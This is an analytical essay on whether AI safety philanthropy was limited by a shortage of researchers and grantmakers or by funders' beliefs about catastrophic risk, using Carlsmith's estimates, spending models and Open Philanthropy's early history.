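# Whether AI safety spending was limited by people to fund or by beliefs about risk

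## The funders, the claim and the words used to state it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Philanthropy has paid for much of it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a small circle of private donors and two small research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded in 2000) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Far richer donors arrived in the 2010s. Staff who advised them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or more, yet for years these donors gave away only a little of the billions of dollars they held.

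*Is effective altruism growing?*, published in July 2021 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors connected with the effective altruism movement had committed about $46 billion and were giving about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of that sum. The movement, which includes 80,000 Hours, tries to work out how money and working lives can do the most good. The figures cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare, and their author called them extremely rough. They also include the paper wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Even so, one might have expected a donor who feared for humanity's survival to spend faster.

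The funders themselves say they spent less because they lacked people, though another possible explanation is that they did not take the danger very seriously. In a May hiring notice, Coefficient Giving (2026), the largest funder in the field, wrote, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." Ten years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation when it had another name, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that its senior staff time was scarcer than money.

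Two claims are folded together here:

- (a) The supply of people and projects set the level of spending.
- (b) Therefore, refining the probability of catastrophe would barely have changed that level.

Grant records, hiring rounds and rejected applications bear directly on (a). The evidence for (b) is less direct, because (b) concerns what would have happened if funders had believed something else. Part (b) also does not follow from (a), because a funder short of good projects might learn that the danger was twice as great and decide that weaker projects were now worth paying for.

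### Who gives the money and what it buys

Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, finds and checks grants for them. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017). It took its current name on 18 November 2025, and reported then that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes and that the couple had committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Because the money and the grantmaking staff are in separate organisations, the staff can be overstretched even when there is plenty of money to give.

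The other donors were much smaller until 2026, when new money began to arrive. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists ten of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs a few funds. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of about $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It relies on donations, so it can run out of money in a year when Good Ventures has plenty.

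In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen sort Coefficient Giving's grants under three headings. "Visibility" covers tests of what new AI models can do, such as whether one could help someone make a biological weapon, along with forecasting and journalism about where AI is going. "Safeguards" covers technical research, such as methods for detecting bad behaviour in a model or keeping thieves from copying it, and policy work (think tanks, academic centres and proposals for rules that large developers would have to follow). "Capacity" covers training, chiefly fellowships, graduate study, career advice and conferences.

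Little AI safety work can be bought ready-made. A foundation that buys bed nets can usually double its order, but one that wants twice as much research on deceptive AI models needs researchers who know how to do it and someone able to lead them.

### Four limits on spending

A funder may spend little on a problem because it lacks money. It may have money but lack grantees, meaning researchers, founders and organisations whose work is good enough to support. It may have money and grantees but lack grantmakers, the staff who find and check good uses for money. Or its leaders may not believe the problem deserves more.

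Public statements often blur these limits, mostly by using "people" to mean either grantmakers or the researchers and founders they fund. In the hiring notice of May 2026, the word referred to Coefficient Giving's own staff, who had more promising opportunities than they could evaluate. That September Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time was the main obstacle to doing more. She also wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, which is a shortage of researchers and founders. A shortage of researchers leaves few good proposals unfunded, whereas a shortage of grantmakers leaves good proposals waiting for review and money unspent. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's grants on AI governance, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026)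 that if the organisation hires one grantmaker fewer, the millions that person would have moved "will just sit in an account for another year".

What limits spending can differ between parts of the field and change over time. In *lukeprog’s quick takes*, Muehlhauser wrote that right-of-centre AI policy work was short of promising opportunities, not money. He added that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this work, and that his team recommended such opportunities to other donors. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* relayed reports from grantmakers in 2023 that money had become scarce.

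Statements of this kind may be accurate, but they aren't measurements. They need some discounting because the people who make them are usually trying to hire or raise money, and stress the shortage of staff or money accordingly. Berger and Oehlsen write of a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck", then end the same essay by saying that many promising efforts remain underfunded and that the next instalment will explain why the field urgently needs more donors.

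The last limit, belief, includes beliefs about whether funding would help as well as about how likely the danger is. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much philanthropic money can do about them. An estimate of the danger helps a funder judge importance. But in 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had long thought AI risk both important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been tractability, because work done so far ahead of the technology might be futile. A funder with that reservation needs a reason to think the research would be useful, which a more precise estimate of the danger would not provide.

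### The bar, the next dollar and the limit that binds

Suppose a woman has saved $60,000 to repair an old house, in a village whose only carpenter can do $3,000 of work a month. She ranks the jobs by how much good each does per dollar: the leaking roof, the rotten windows, the porch, then the garden fence. The *marginal return* is the good done by her next dollar. It falls as she works down the list, while the average over all her dollars stays high because of the roof. Her *funding bar* is the lowest return per dollar she will pay for. She may, for example, leave the fence and keep the money for repairs the house will need in later years.

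The *binding constraint* is the limit that would change her total spending if it loosened slightly. Here it is the carpenter's hours. Another $10,000 in the bank would leave this month's spending at $3,000, whereas a second carpenter would raise it. If the forecast chance of a wet winter rises from 30% to 40%, she still spends $3,000 as long as the carpenter is fully booked with jobs above her bar. The total changes only if she responds to the forecast by doing something she had thought too expensive, such as paying a carpenter from the next town double to make the drive.

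Benjamin Todd (2022), in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, defines the bar for philanthropy in a similar way. If donors ranked all the opportunities they will meet over the coming decades and funded them from the top until the money ran out, the last grant would mark the bar. The bar therefore depends on how much money there is and on the supply of opportunities. The clearest figures come from GiveWell's charities in global health. In about 2015, the marginal charity did roughly ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households. The figure was roughly seven times in 2021 and eight times in 2022. AI safety has no comparable unit, but its funders reason along the same lines. Muehlhauser gave the bar as one reason why good groups can lack money while Coefficient Giving has plenty, since some of them could do good with more money, but not enough to meet the bar.

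This complicates part (a). "There are too few good projects" always means too few that meet the standard the funder sets. A funder who thinks the danger is low, or who hopes to find better uses for the money later, could set a higher standard and make good projects look scarce.

Many people in the field describe the situation of Open Philanthropy's early years as a "funding overhang". *What I mean by “funding overhang”* explains the term by describing the opposite case. Many academic subjects have more qualified people than posts, so additional applicants improve the quality of the work but hardly change how many people have jobs, while additional money creates jobs at once. In a funding overhang, most additional money goes unspent in that field, though donors can usually move it elsewhere. Todd helped to spread the phrase but later gave it up. He thought it suggested that there is a correct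 amount of money, when in fact more money always does some good, though less as the total grows. He instead describes fields as more or less constrained by funding relative to other things. Part (a) is best read as a relative claim of this kind, that in a given year an additional researcher or grantmaker would have raised spending far more than an additional million dollars.

### Risk estimates and timelines

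A risk estimate is a stated probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of any future humanity could realistically have. Carlsmith split the estimate into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises hold.

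| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
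| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In a note of May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

He did not think his numbers were firm. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The revision from 5% to above 10% falls well inside the wider range. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that no method can justify such figures, because there are no past cases to count and no theory to derive them from. If that is right, funders could not have obtained a more exact probability.

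Carlsmith also did not address what anyone could do to lower the risk, or how such work compares with work on other problems. A funder therefore cannot derive a budget from his 5% estimate without also judging what the next grant would achieve.

Timelines are beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive. They are easy to confuse with beliefs about how dangerous it will be, because an estimate of risk by a given date depends on both. Carlsmith's first premise is a timelines forecast. Raising its probability from 65% to 90% and leaving the other premises unchanged would raise his overall estimate from about 5% to about 7%, even if nobody thought AI any more dangerous once built. Certainty on that premise would give only about 8%, so earlier arrival cannot by itself account for his later figure of above 10%.

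When Open Philanthropy (2023) invited essays that might change its mind, it posed two separate questions. The first was the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive by 2043. The second was the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given that AGI arrives by 2070. Estimates from staff on the judging panel ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second. Open Philanthropy was making grants in this field even though its own staff's estimates of the danger differed as much as tenfold.

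Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive can change a funder's spending even when its view of the danger stays the same. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, defining it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. He wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. In 2026, during a roughly sixfold rise in AI safety spending over two years, Oehlsen's first reason for giving faster was also about timing: transformative AI might come sooner than many experts had expected. Neither argued that AI had become more likely to go wrong once built. A budget that grows because of beliefs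 about timing is not evidence against part (b), but it shows that beliefs, as well as the supply of people, can change what a funder spends.

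## When a better risk estimate changes a budget and when it does not

Part (b) of the funders' claim is that a more exact probability of catastrophe would barely have changed their spending. In economic terms, whether this is true depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows and on what else the funders could do with the money.

### The spending rule

A funder trying to do as much good as possible adds to its AI safety budget for as long as the next dollar does more good there than elsewhere. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the funder spends nothing, S the stakes (how much a catastrophe would destroy), and r(x) the share of the risk that x dollars of work removes. The work then does p × S × r(x) of good. The next dollar does p × S × r′(x), where r′(x) is the further share of the risk that one more dollar removes. This share falls as x grows. If b is the funding bar, in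 the same units of good per dollar, the funder should stop at the x where

p × S × r′(x) = b

Suppose the probability of catastrophe, p, is 10%, and another $1 million of research would remove a thousandth of that risk. A grant for the research would lower p by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. If p is really 20%, the same grant would lower it by two chances in 10,000, and a funder that turned the grant down before may now approve it.

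Doubling p has the same effect on the budget as doubling r′(x) or halving b, and no value of p justifies a grant for which r′(x) is zero. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to individuals, arguing that someone choosing to work on AI safety needs a high enough chance of personally averting a catastrophe, however likely it is. A reader replied that safety work also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. If a project does more harm than good, r′(x) is negative, and a higher p makes the project worse.

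### A sharp limit on good projects

The numbers in this and the following examples are invented. Suppose that $100 million is enough to fund every strong group in the field in a given year, and that when p is 10%, each of those dollars does ten times as much good as the bar requires. The next $100 million can go only to weaker projects, such as groups with no experienced leader, and does half as much good per dollar as the bar requires, so the funder stops at $100 million.

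Both returns rise and fall in proportion to p.

| p | Return on the first $100 million, as a multiple of the bar | Return on the next $100 million | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | $0 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | $100 million |
| 10% | 10 | 0.5 | $100 million |
| 15% | 15 | 0.75 | $100 million |
| 30% | 30 | 1.5 | $200 million |

The best budget is $100 million for every p between 1% and 20%, so a revision like Carlsmith's, from about 5% to above 10%, would not change it. Here part (b) does follow from part (a), because the weak projects return one-twentieth as much as the strong ones, which lets p vary twentyfold without changing the budget. If the weak projects had returned 0.9 times the bar at a p of 10%, a rise to 12% would have been enough to justify funding them. So a shortage of good projects supports part (b) only if the rejected projects fall well below the bar.

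A funder can use the same numbers to work out what a better estimate is worth. The value of information is how much a funder can expect its decision to improve if it learns something before deciding. Suppose research will establish whether p is 5% or 15%, and the two are equally likely. Without the research, the funder would use the average, 10%, and spend $100 million. It would also spend $100 million after either answer, so the research is worth nothing for this decision, even though one answer puts the risk of the world ending three times as high as the other.

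Now suppose the answer will be 5% or 30%, again with equal chance. The average is 17.5%, so without the research the funder still spends $100 million. If the answer is 30%, the weaker projects return 1.5 times the bar, and putting $100 million into them does as much good as $150 million spent at the bar, a gain of $50 million. If the answer is 5%, the funder's spending doesn't change, so there is no gain. A 50% chance of gaining $50 million makes the research worth $25 million, measured in dollars spent at the bar.

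An estimate can also be worth paying for because it stops a funder from spending. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. The average is 25%, so a funder without the estimate spends the full $200 million. If the estimate is 10%, the funder avoids putting $100 million into projects half as good as the bar, which is again a gain of $50 million.

### A gradual decline

Projects may instead get worse gradually, with no clear break between strong and weak. Suppose that r′(x) equals k × x^(−η), where k is a constant and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how steeply returns fall. Putting this into the spending rule and solving for x gives

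x = (p × S × k ÷ b)^(1/η)

so the best budget varies as p to the power 1/η.

| η | Return on the next dollar after the budget doubles, as a share of what it was | Effect on the best budget of doubling p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 62% | multiplied by 2.69 |
| 1 | 50% | multiplied by 2 |
| 2 | 25% | multiplied by 1.41 |
| 4 | 6% | multiplied by 1.19 |

Part (b) is roughly right when η is 4, because good projects run out so fast that doubling the risk estimate adds only a fifth to the budget. It is wrong when η is 1 or less, because the budget then grows at least as fast as the risk estimate.

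Nobody has measured η for AI safety, but a few people have guessed at it. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* (2023) that Open Philanthropy expected roughly logarithmic returns on research, advocacy and other work that depends on people. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, so η is 1. Cook and Corlouer guessed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that research grows as spending to the power 0.3. If risk falls in proportion to research, η is then 0.7. Cook supplied the paper's guesses and spent as little as five minutes on some of them.

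Some old grant estimates suggest a steeper decline. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, from 2019, covers 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million in all. By staff's rough estimates, every grant would do at least 100 times as much good as giving the money to an average American, but only eight, worth about $32 million, would do at least 1,000 times as much. A bar ten times higher would therefore have cut this spending to 44% of what it was. Since the budget depends on the ratio of p to b, a tenfold fall in p would do the same, which implies that η is about 2.8 and that doubling p would add 28% to the budget. This is weak evidence because the grants had nothing to do with AI, one of them made up more than half of the $32 million, and staff had mostly looked for grants that would clear the 100-times bar.

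*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same rule to a whole country, which can either consume its income or spend some of it on making AI safer, and here the budget responds differently to risk. The model assumes that half of the risk is removable and that each dollar removes a fixed fraction of the removable risk that remains. Doubling the risk therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the budget instead of multiplying it. The best level of spending over the coming decade is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk of extinction is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. If the risk is only 0.1%, the best level is zero, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones counts only the lives of people now alive, at $10 million each.

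Taken at face value, these figures imply that the exact risk matters a good deal to the ideal budget but hardly at all to the next spending decision. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)*, by Growiec and Prettner, estimates that society should pay 10% or more of consumption each year to remove the risk entirely, even if the risk is only about 1%, and that actual spending on AI safety is close to zero. A government that accepted either analysis would have to spend far more, whichever risk estimate it believed. But no one has offered a way to remove the risk entirely, and a government that couldn't find enough competent people to fund would reach the same limit as the philanthropists, long before its spending reached even 1% of GDP.

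### Money that can only go to AI safety

So far we have assumed that the funding bar stays fixed when p changes. That makes sense if the alternative to an AI safety grant is something such as malaria treatment, but not for a dedicated pool, where the only alternative to funding AI safety now is funding it later.

Suppose a funder has $1 billion for AI safety and will spend part of it now and the rest in ten years. A dollar spent now does p × S × r′(x) of good. A dollar saved for later, with interest, also does good in proportion to p × S, so p and S cancel when the funder compares the two. If the funder comes to think the danger is twice as great, it should value every grant twice as much, including the grants it is saving for, so it has no new reason to spend sooner.

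Timelines do affect the best budget, because the saved money comes too late if transformative AI arrives within the ten years. Let q be the probability that it does. With logarithmic returns in both periods, the best amount to spend now is $1 billion divided by (2 − q), whatever the value of p. That is $556 million if q is 20%, $667 million if it is 50% and $833 million if it is 80%.

Cook and Corlouer built a much fuller model of this choice, in which one funder controls all the money reserved for AI risk and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers and savings. They solved for the spending schedule that gives AGI the best chance of going well. For 2022 to 2030, the best spending rate ranged from about 5% to 35% of the funder's capital a year, while the community was actually spending at most 3%. At a medium level of difficulty, the best rate was about 30% a year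 if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050.

Cook and Corlouer's results also show a limit to the cancellation. They varied how hard it is to make AGI safe. In their model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as the funder builds up research and influence, so early work on a hard problem achieves little until enough has accumulated. With a median date of 2030, moving from an easy problem to a hard one raised the best spending rate from about 25% to 35%, because the funder had to build up quickly or not at all. With a median date of 2040, the same change lowered it from about 18% to between 6% and 8%, because the funder did better to save until it could afford a bigger effort. So if a funder's risk estimate rises because the technical problem looks harder, the best schedule can change in either direction. It stays the same only if the new belief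 raises the value of work now and work later in the same proportion.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors had committed about $4 billion to AI risk, so a rate of 35% would mean giving away $1.4 billion in a year. By their highest count, Open Philanthropy had given the field about $244 million since 2015. They acknowledged that funders seemed to lack both staff to vet grants and projects that could absorb a lot of money. The model cannot represent such a shortage easing because it holds the rate of diminishing returns constant over time, which is a serious gap in its advice. The model also has about 40 parameters for the user to set. It supports faster spending much more strongly than it supports any particular rate.

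A follow-up by Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to calculate how much a funder with a dedicated pool gains from better timelines. It compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder that went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, improved its chance of success by about 40%. The opposite correction improved it by about 20%. If the funder's confidence in either forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, the gain was small or nil, because a slightly wrong spending schedule does almost as well as the best one.

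Few funding pools are reserved entirely for AI safety. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who fund only safety research until AGI arrives, then get some value from any money left over. Because their savings have a use besides safety, the level of risk can affect how much they should spend before AGI arrives.

The risk estimate cancels out in a similar way when AI companies divide computing power, as foundations divide money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from a company's customers or from its work on more capable models. In the model, a regulator caps how much service customers can lose, so the sacrifice is fixed in advance, like the size of a dedicated pool. The answer depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could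 use once the period of rapid progress is over. If that share is above 63.5%, taking the power from customers causes a smaller loss; below that, the company should also slow its capability research. The threshold was the same whether Gan set the probability of catastrophe at 75% or 25%.

### When safety work changes the odds

The spending rule assumes that a given piece of work removes a fixed share of the risk, so its value is proportional to p. This assumption becomes implausible when p is high. If catastrophe is 95% likely because the problem is very hard, a research result that would have removed a tenth of the risk had the risk been small may achieve almost nothing.

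We could instead assume that the work cuts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a 10% probability means odds of one to nine. Cutting them by a fixed proportion subtracts a fixed amount from their logarithm, the log-odds. A small shift in the log-odds changes the probability by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p). In Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, each unit of preparedness likewise adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success. The table gives the effect of a programme that cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth.

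| p before the programme | p × (1 − p) | Fall in p, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.91 |
| 35% | 0.2275 | 2.36 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 2.63 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 0.99 |

For small shifts, the programme is worth 1.89 times as much at a risk estimate of 10% as at 5%, but only 1.10 times as much at 50% as at 35%. Its value falls as the estimate rises above 50%, so a funder who puts the risk at 90% should value the programme about as highly as one who puts it at 10%.

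If safety work shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount, its value differs only about fivefold across the judging panel's range of 5% to 50%. Most of that difference is at the low end, with the value more than tripling between 5% and 20%. People who think catastrophe quite likely can therefore disagree about its probability without disagreeing much about the budget.

### The bar depends on belief

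The most serious objection to part (b) is that which projects count as good enough depends partly on p. Suppose a training course for new researchers returns 0.6 times the bar when p is 5%. A funder who believes p is 5% rejects the course as too weak and reports that good projects are hard to find. A funder who believes p is 10% estimates the return at 1.2 times the bar and funds it. Both may honestly say that talent is scarce.

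The objection holds only if the bar stays fixed when p rises, which requires AI safety to compete with other causes for the same money. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes Open Philanthropy's method as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until the next dollar would do as much good in one as in another. But that account covers global health and wellbeing, which Oehlsen distinguishes from the organisation's spending on catastrophic risks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that a couple of years earlier, because of considerations about animals and future generations, it had stopped formally applying its old benchmark, cash transfers to very poor people, to all its giving.

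The separation was incomplete, though. Open Philanthropy's bar for global health had been between 1,100 and 1,200 times the value of a dollar to an average American, and by 2023 it had raised the bar to slightly over 2,000 times. Berger and Oehlsen gave several reasons, including a fall of about a third in the money available since the end of 2021. They also wrote that growth in opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks had helped lead them to reconsider how to divide money between the two portfolios. A change in how leaders saw catastrophic risk could therefore move money between them, though probably only when leaders revisited the division.

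*What does good look like for longtermism* starts from a standard of £5,000 for each life saved in global health. If a funder applied the same standard to extinction risk, cutting that risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth at least £4 billion, because it would save at least 800,000 lives in expectation. A £1 million grant would then pass if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 40 million, which is one four-millionth of the risk if p is 10% and one two-millionth if p is 5%. No grantmaker can tell a project that removes one fraction from a project that removes the other. A funder that applied this standard and still turned projects down would have to think those projects achieved practically nothing or did harm, and correcting p from 5% to 10% would rarely change its mind.

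So the objection is strongest when the funding bar is somewhere in between, high enough that ordinary projects fail it but fixed enough that some of them pass when the risk estimate p rises.

### Capacity takes time to build

Part (b) is also more plausible for next year's budget than for the next decade's. The supply of experienced researchers is nearly fixed this year, but a funder can pay for fellowships, doctoral places and new organisations so that there are more people to fund later. Cook and Corlouer made the same point about their own model, writing that returns will probably fall less steeply in future because grantmakers can seed projects.

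For the funder with a sharp limit of $100 million, a dollar given to a strong group does five times as much good as the bar requires when p is 5%. After subtracting the dollar itself, the funder should therefore pay up to $4 in training and recruitment to make room for one more such dollar. When p is 10%, it should pay up to $9. This year's research budget is the same at either estimate, but a funder who believes 10% will accept expensive training schemes that a funder who believes 5% will reject. Several years later, the funder who believes 10% will have more strong groups to support and a larger budget.

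This reasoning holds only if the new researchers are trained in time to help. If there is an even chance that they won't be, the most the funder should pay at 10% falls from $9 to $4.50. The reasoning also requires the funder to hold AI safety and other causes to the same bar. In a pool dedicated to AI safety, a higher p raises the value of training, research now and research later in the same proportion, so it gives no reason to favour training.

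Promises to staff also slow the response. Berger and Oehlsen reported that about 75% of the projected 2024 spending in Open Philanthropy's own global health programmes came from budgets it had already promised to programme officers. Its support for GiveWell's recommendations could change faster, and fell from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. Many of those grants buy goods such as preventive malaria drugs, whose returns decline slowly, and many are close enough to the funding bar that a small change in it decides whether they go ahead. Grants far above or below the bar are hardly affected. AI safety research is more like the work that depends on people, so if a funder changed its mind about the risk, its grants would probably take years to reflect the change.

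### Decisions that depend on the estimate

A better estimate of p is most likely to change what a funder does in these situations:

- The funder has not yet entered the field. Berger and Oehlsen expected the bar to matter most in decisions to launch new programmes, which usually come with a budget for several years so as to attract a good leader. Moving from 0.1% to 5% could justify hiring that person. Moving from 5% to 10% a year later would find much of the money already promised.
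- The funder is dividing money between AI safety and causes such as global health. The value of a malaria grant does not depend on the danger from AI, so p does not cancel.
- The estimate is already close to a threshold. With the sharp limit described above, going from 18% to 22% doubles the best budget, while going from 5% to 15% leaves it alone.
- The revision is very large. Even when returns fall so steeply that η is 4, a hundredfold rise in p multiplies the best budget by about three.
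- The funder is choosing which risks to work on. Suppose it has $100 million for AI and pandemics, thinks the stakes and the returns on work are the same for both, and expects those returns to be logarithmic. It should then divide the money in proportion to the two probabilities. At 6% for AI and 3% for pandemics, AI gets $67 million. If the estimate for AI doubles to 12%, AI gets $80 million, and the funder still spends $100 million in total.

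## Open Philanthropy, 2015 to 2021: more money than people to fund

When Karnofsky made AI a top priority for Open Philanthropy in May 2016, he doubted that the organisation would find any very large grants to make that year. He mainly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly. He normally counted this against a cause, but he made an exception for AI because he thought the case for it was strong enough.

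So beliefs about AI still mattered despite the shortage of staff, because they determined how Open Philanthropy used its staff time. It spent hours on AI that would probably have produced more grants that year in another field.

Open Philanthropy's case for funding AI safety depended in large part on beliefs about timing. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10% with what he called moderate robustness, but only at least 1% with high robustness. He gave no figure for the probability of catastrophe. He had encountered very large differences of opinion about the danger of a catastrophic accident, and could imagine changing his own view significantly within a year or so.

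Timing also affected whether he thought research could help. He had long given weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be irrelevant. That argument was much weaker if the technology might be only twenty years away. His beliefs about timing therefore raised AI's rank among the focus areas, which increased its share of staff time. The amount of money given still depended on whom the staff could find to fund.

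Some people were already available to fund. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Elon Musk provided most of the programme's money. Many strong academics applied, and a panel of experts chose among them. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose. He also thought that some existing safety organisations could use substantially more money. By 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

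Open Philanthropy also held back because it feared doing harm, since publicity about AI risk might bring premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. Karnofsky promised to seek a lot of advice before committing to major grants, and his team had already held 25 conversations with AI researchers outside its usual circle. A funder with this worry would have started slowly even if it had many good applicants.

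### Creating people to fund

Over the next two years Open Philanthropy tried to create the grantees it lacked. Dewey (2017), who ran its AI programme, explained how in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The programme put much of its effort into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators intend. Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, but a new research field needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal. It also gave other professors planning grants, held a workshop for current and possible grantees, and prepared a fellowship for doctoral students.

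This took a lot of staff time. Dewey said the research problems he thought most important were a little unusual and difficult to communicate, so staff had to get to know each professor and talk through possible projects. The shortage of researchers thus made the shortage of grantmakers worse, because a grantmaker who has to help design projects can handle fewer of them.

AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should act as AI becomes powerful, was even harder. Dewey knew of no academic field that combined the necessary knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning. He said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build one, and described its grants in this area as scattered and experimental.

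Dewey's reasoning supports part (b) of the funders' claim. Some of the people he consulted expected engineers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of making AI useful, while others saw many unsolved problems and thought the work was already late. He was highly uncertain who was right but thought the grants made sense anyway. If the problems turned out to be easy, the world would have a research field it didn't need, which he considered a good worst case. Timing still mattered to him, and a major test for any piece of work was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about twenty years.

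By early 2018 Open Philanthropy had about 20 staff and was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year across all causes. In an interview titled *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky called the organisation "money heavy". He said it could fund the best opportunities it saw in AI and biosecurity without coming close to using up the available capital. It was choosing the winners of its new fellowship and wanted to hire three AI specialists. One would compare the technical research programmes, which nobody yet did full time. The existing technical team was fully occupied with designing grants and fellowships for academics.

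Another of the three would study timelines. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had based its 10% estimate on conversations with technical advisers and some internal analysis, and that he did not think it had done a wonderful job. Although the organisation was desperate for staff, it was willing to have one person work full-time on improving a forecast. This suggests that its leaders thought better estimates might change something, although this estimate concerned when AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

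Wiblin put something close to part (b) to Karnofsky, asking whether the exact division of money between causes matters if returns fall sharply in small fields such as AI safety, as long as each field gets some. Karnofsky replied that he had roughly thought it didn't at the beginning, when the organisation mostly needed experience. He now cared more because field-building would create more projects to fund later, and because there was probably always something to spend money on. For example, someone who puts enormous value on the far future might think that laboratories to detect outbreaks in poor countries do more good in expectation than excellent research on terrible diseases, even if the laboratories look like a weak use of money. On that view, whether projects seem scarce depends on how good a project has to be.

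### Why total giving stayed level

The 2018 hiring round shows how slowly Open Philanthropy could grow. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. Open Philanthropy gave trials to about 12 people and hired five, according to *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Todd thought that Open Philanthropy, which had billions of dollars, would have hired more of the 12 if they could have started useful work at once, and that it lacked managers to train the others. The trials were harder to run than Open Philanthropy had hoped, and it decided not to repeat them on that scale the next year.

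The largest AI grant of 2018 provided five years of funding to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Todd later gave people who could found such a centre as an example of what the field lacked. Without a founder like that to lead them, even a hundred promising graduates cannot put a large grant to use.

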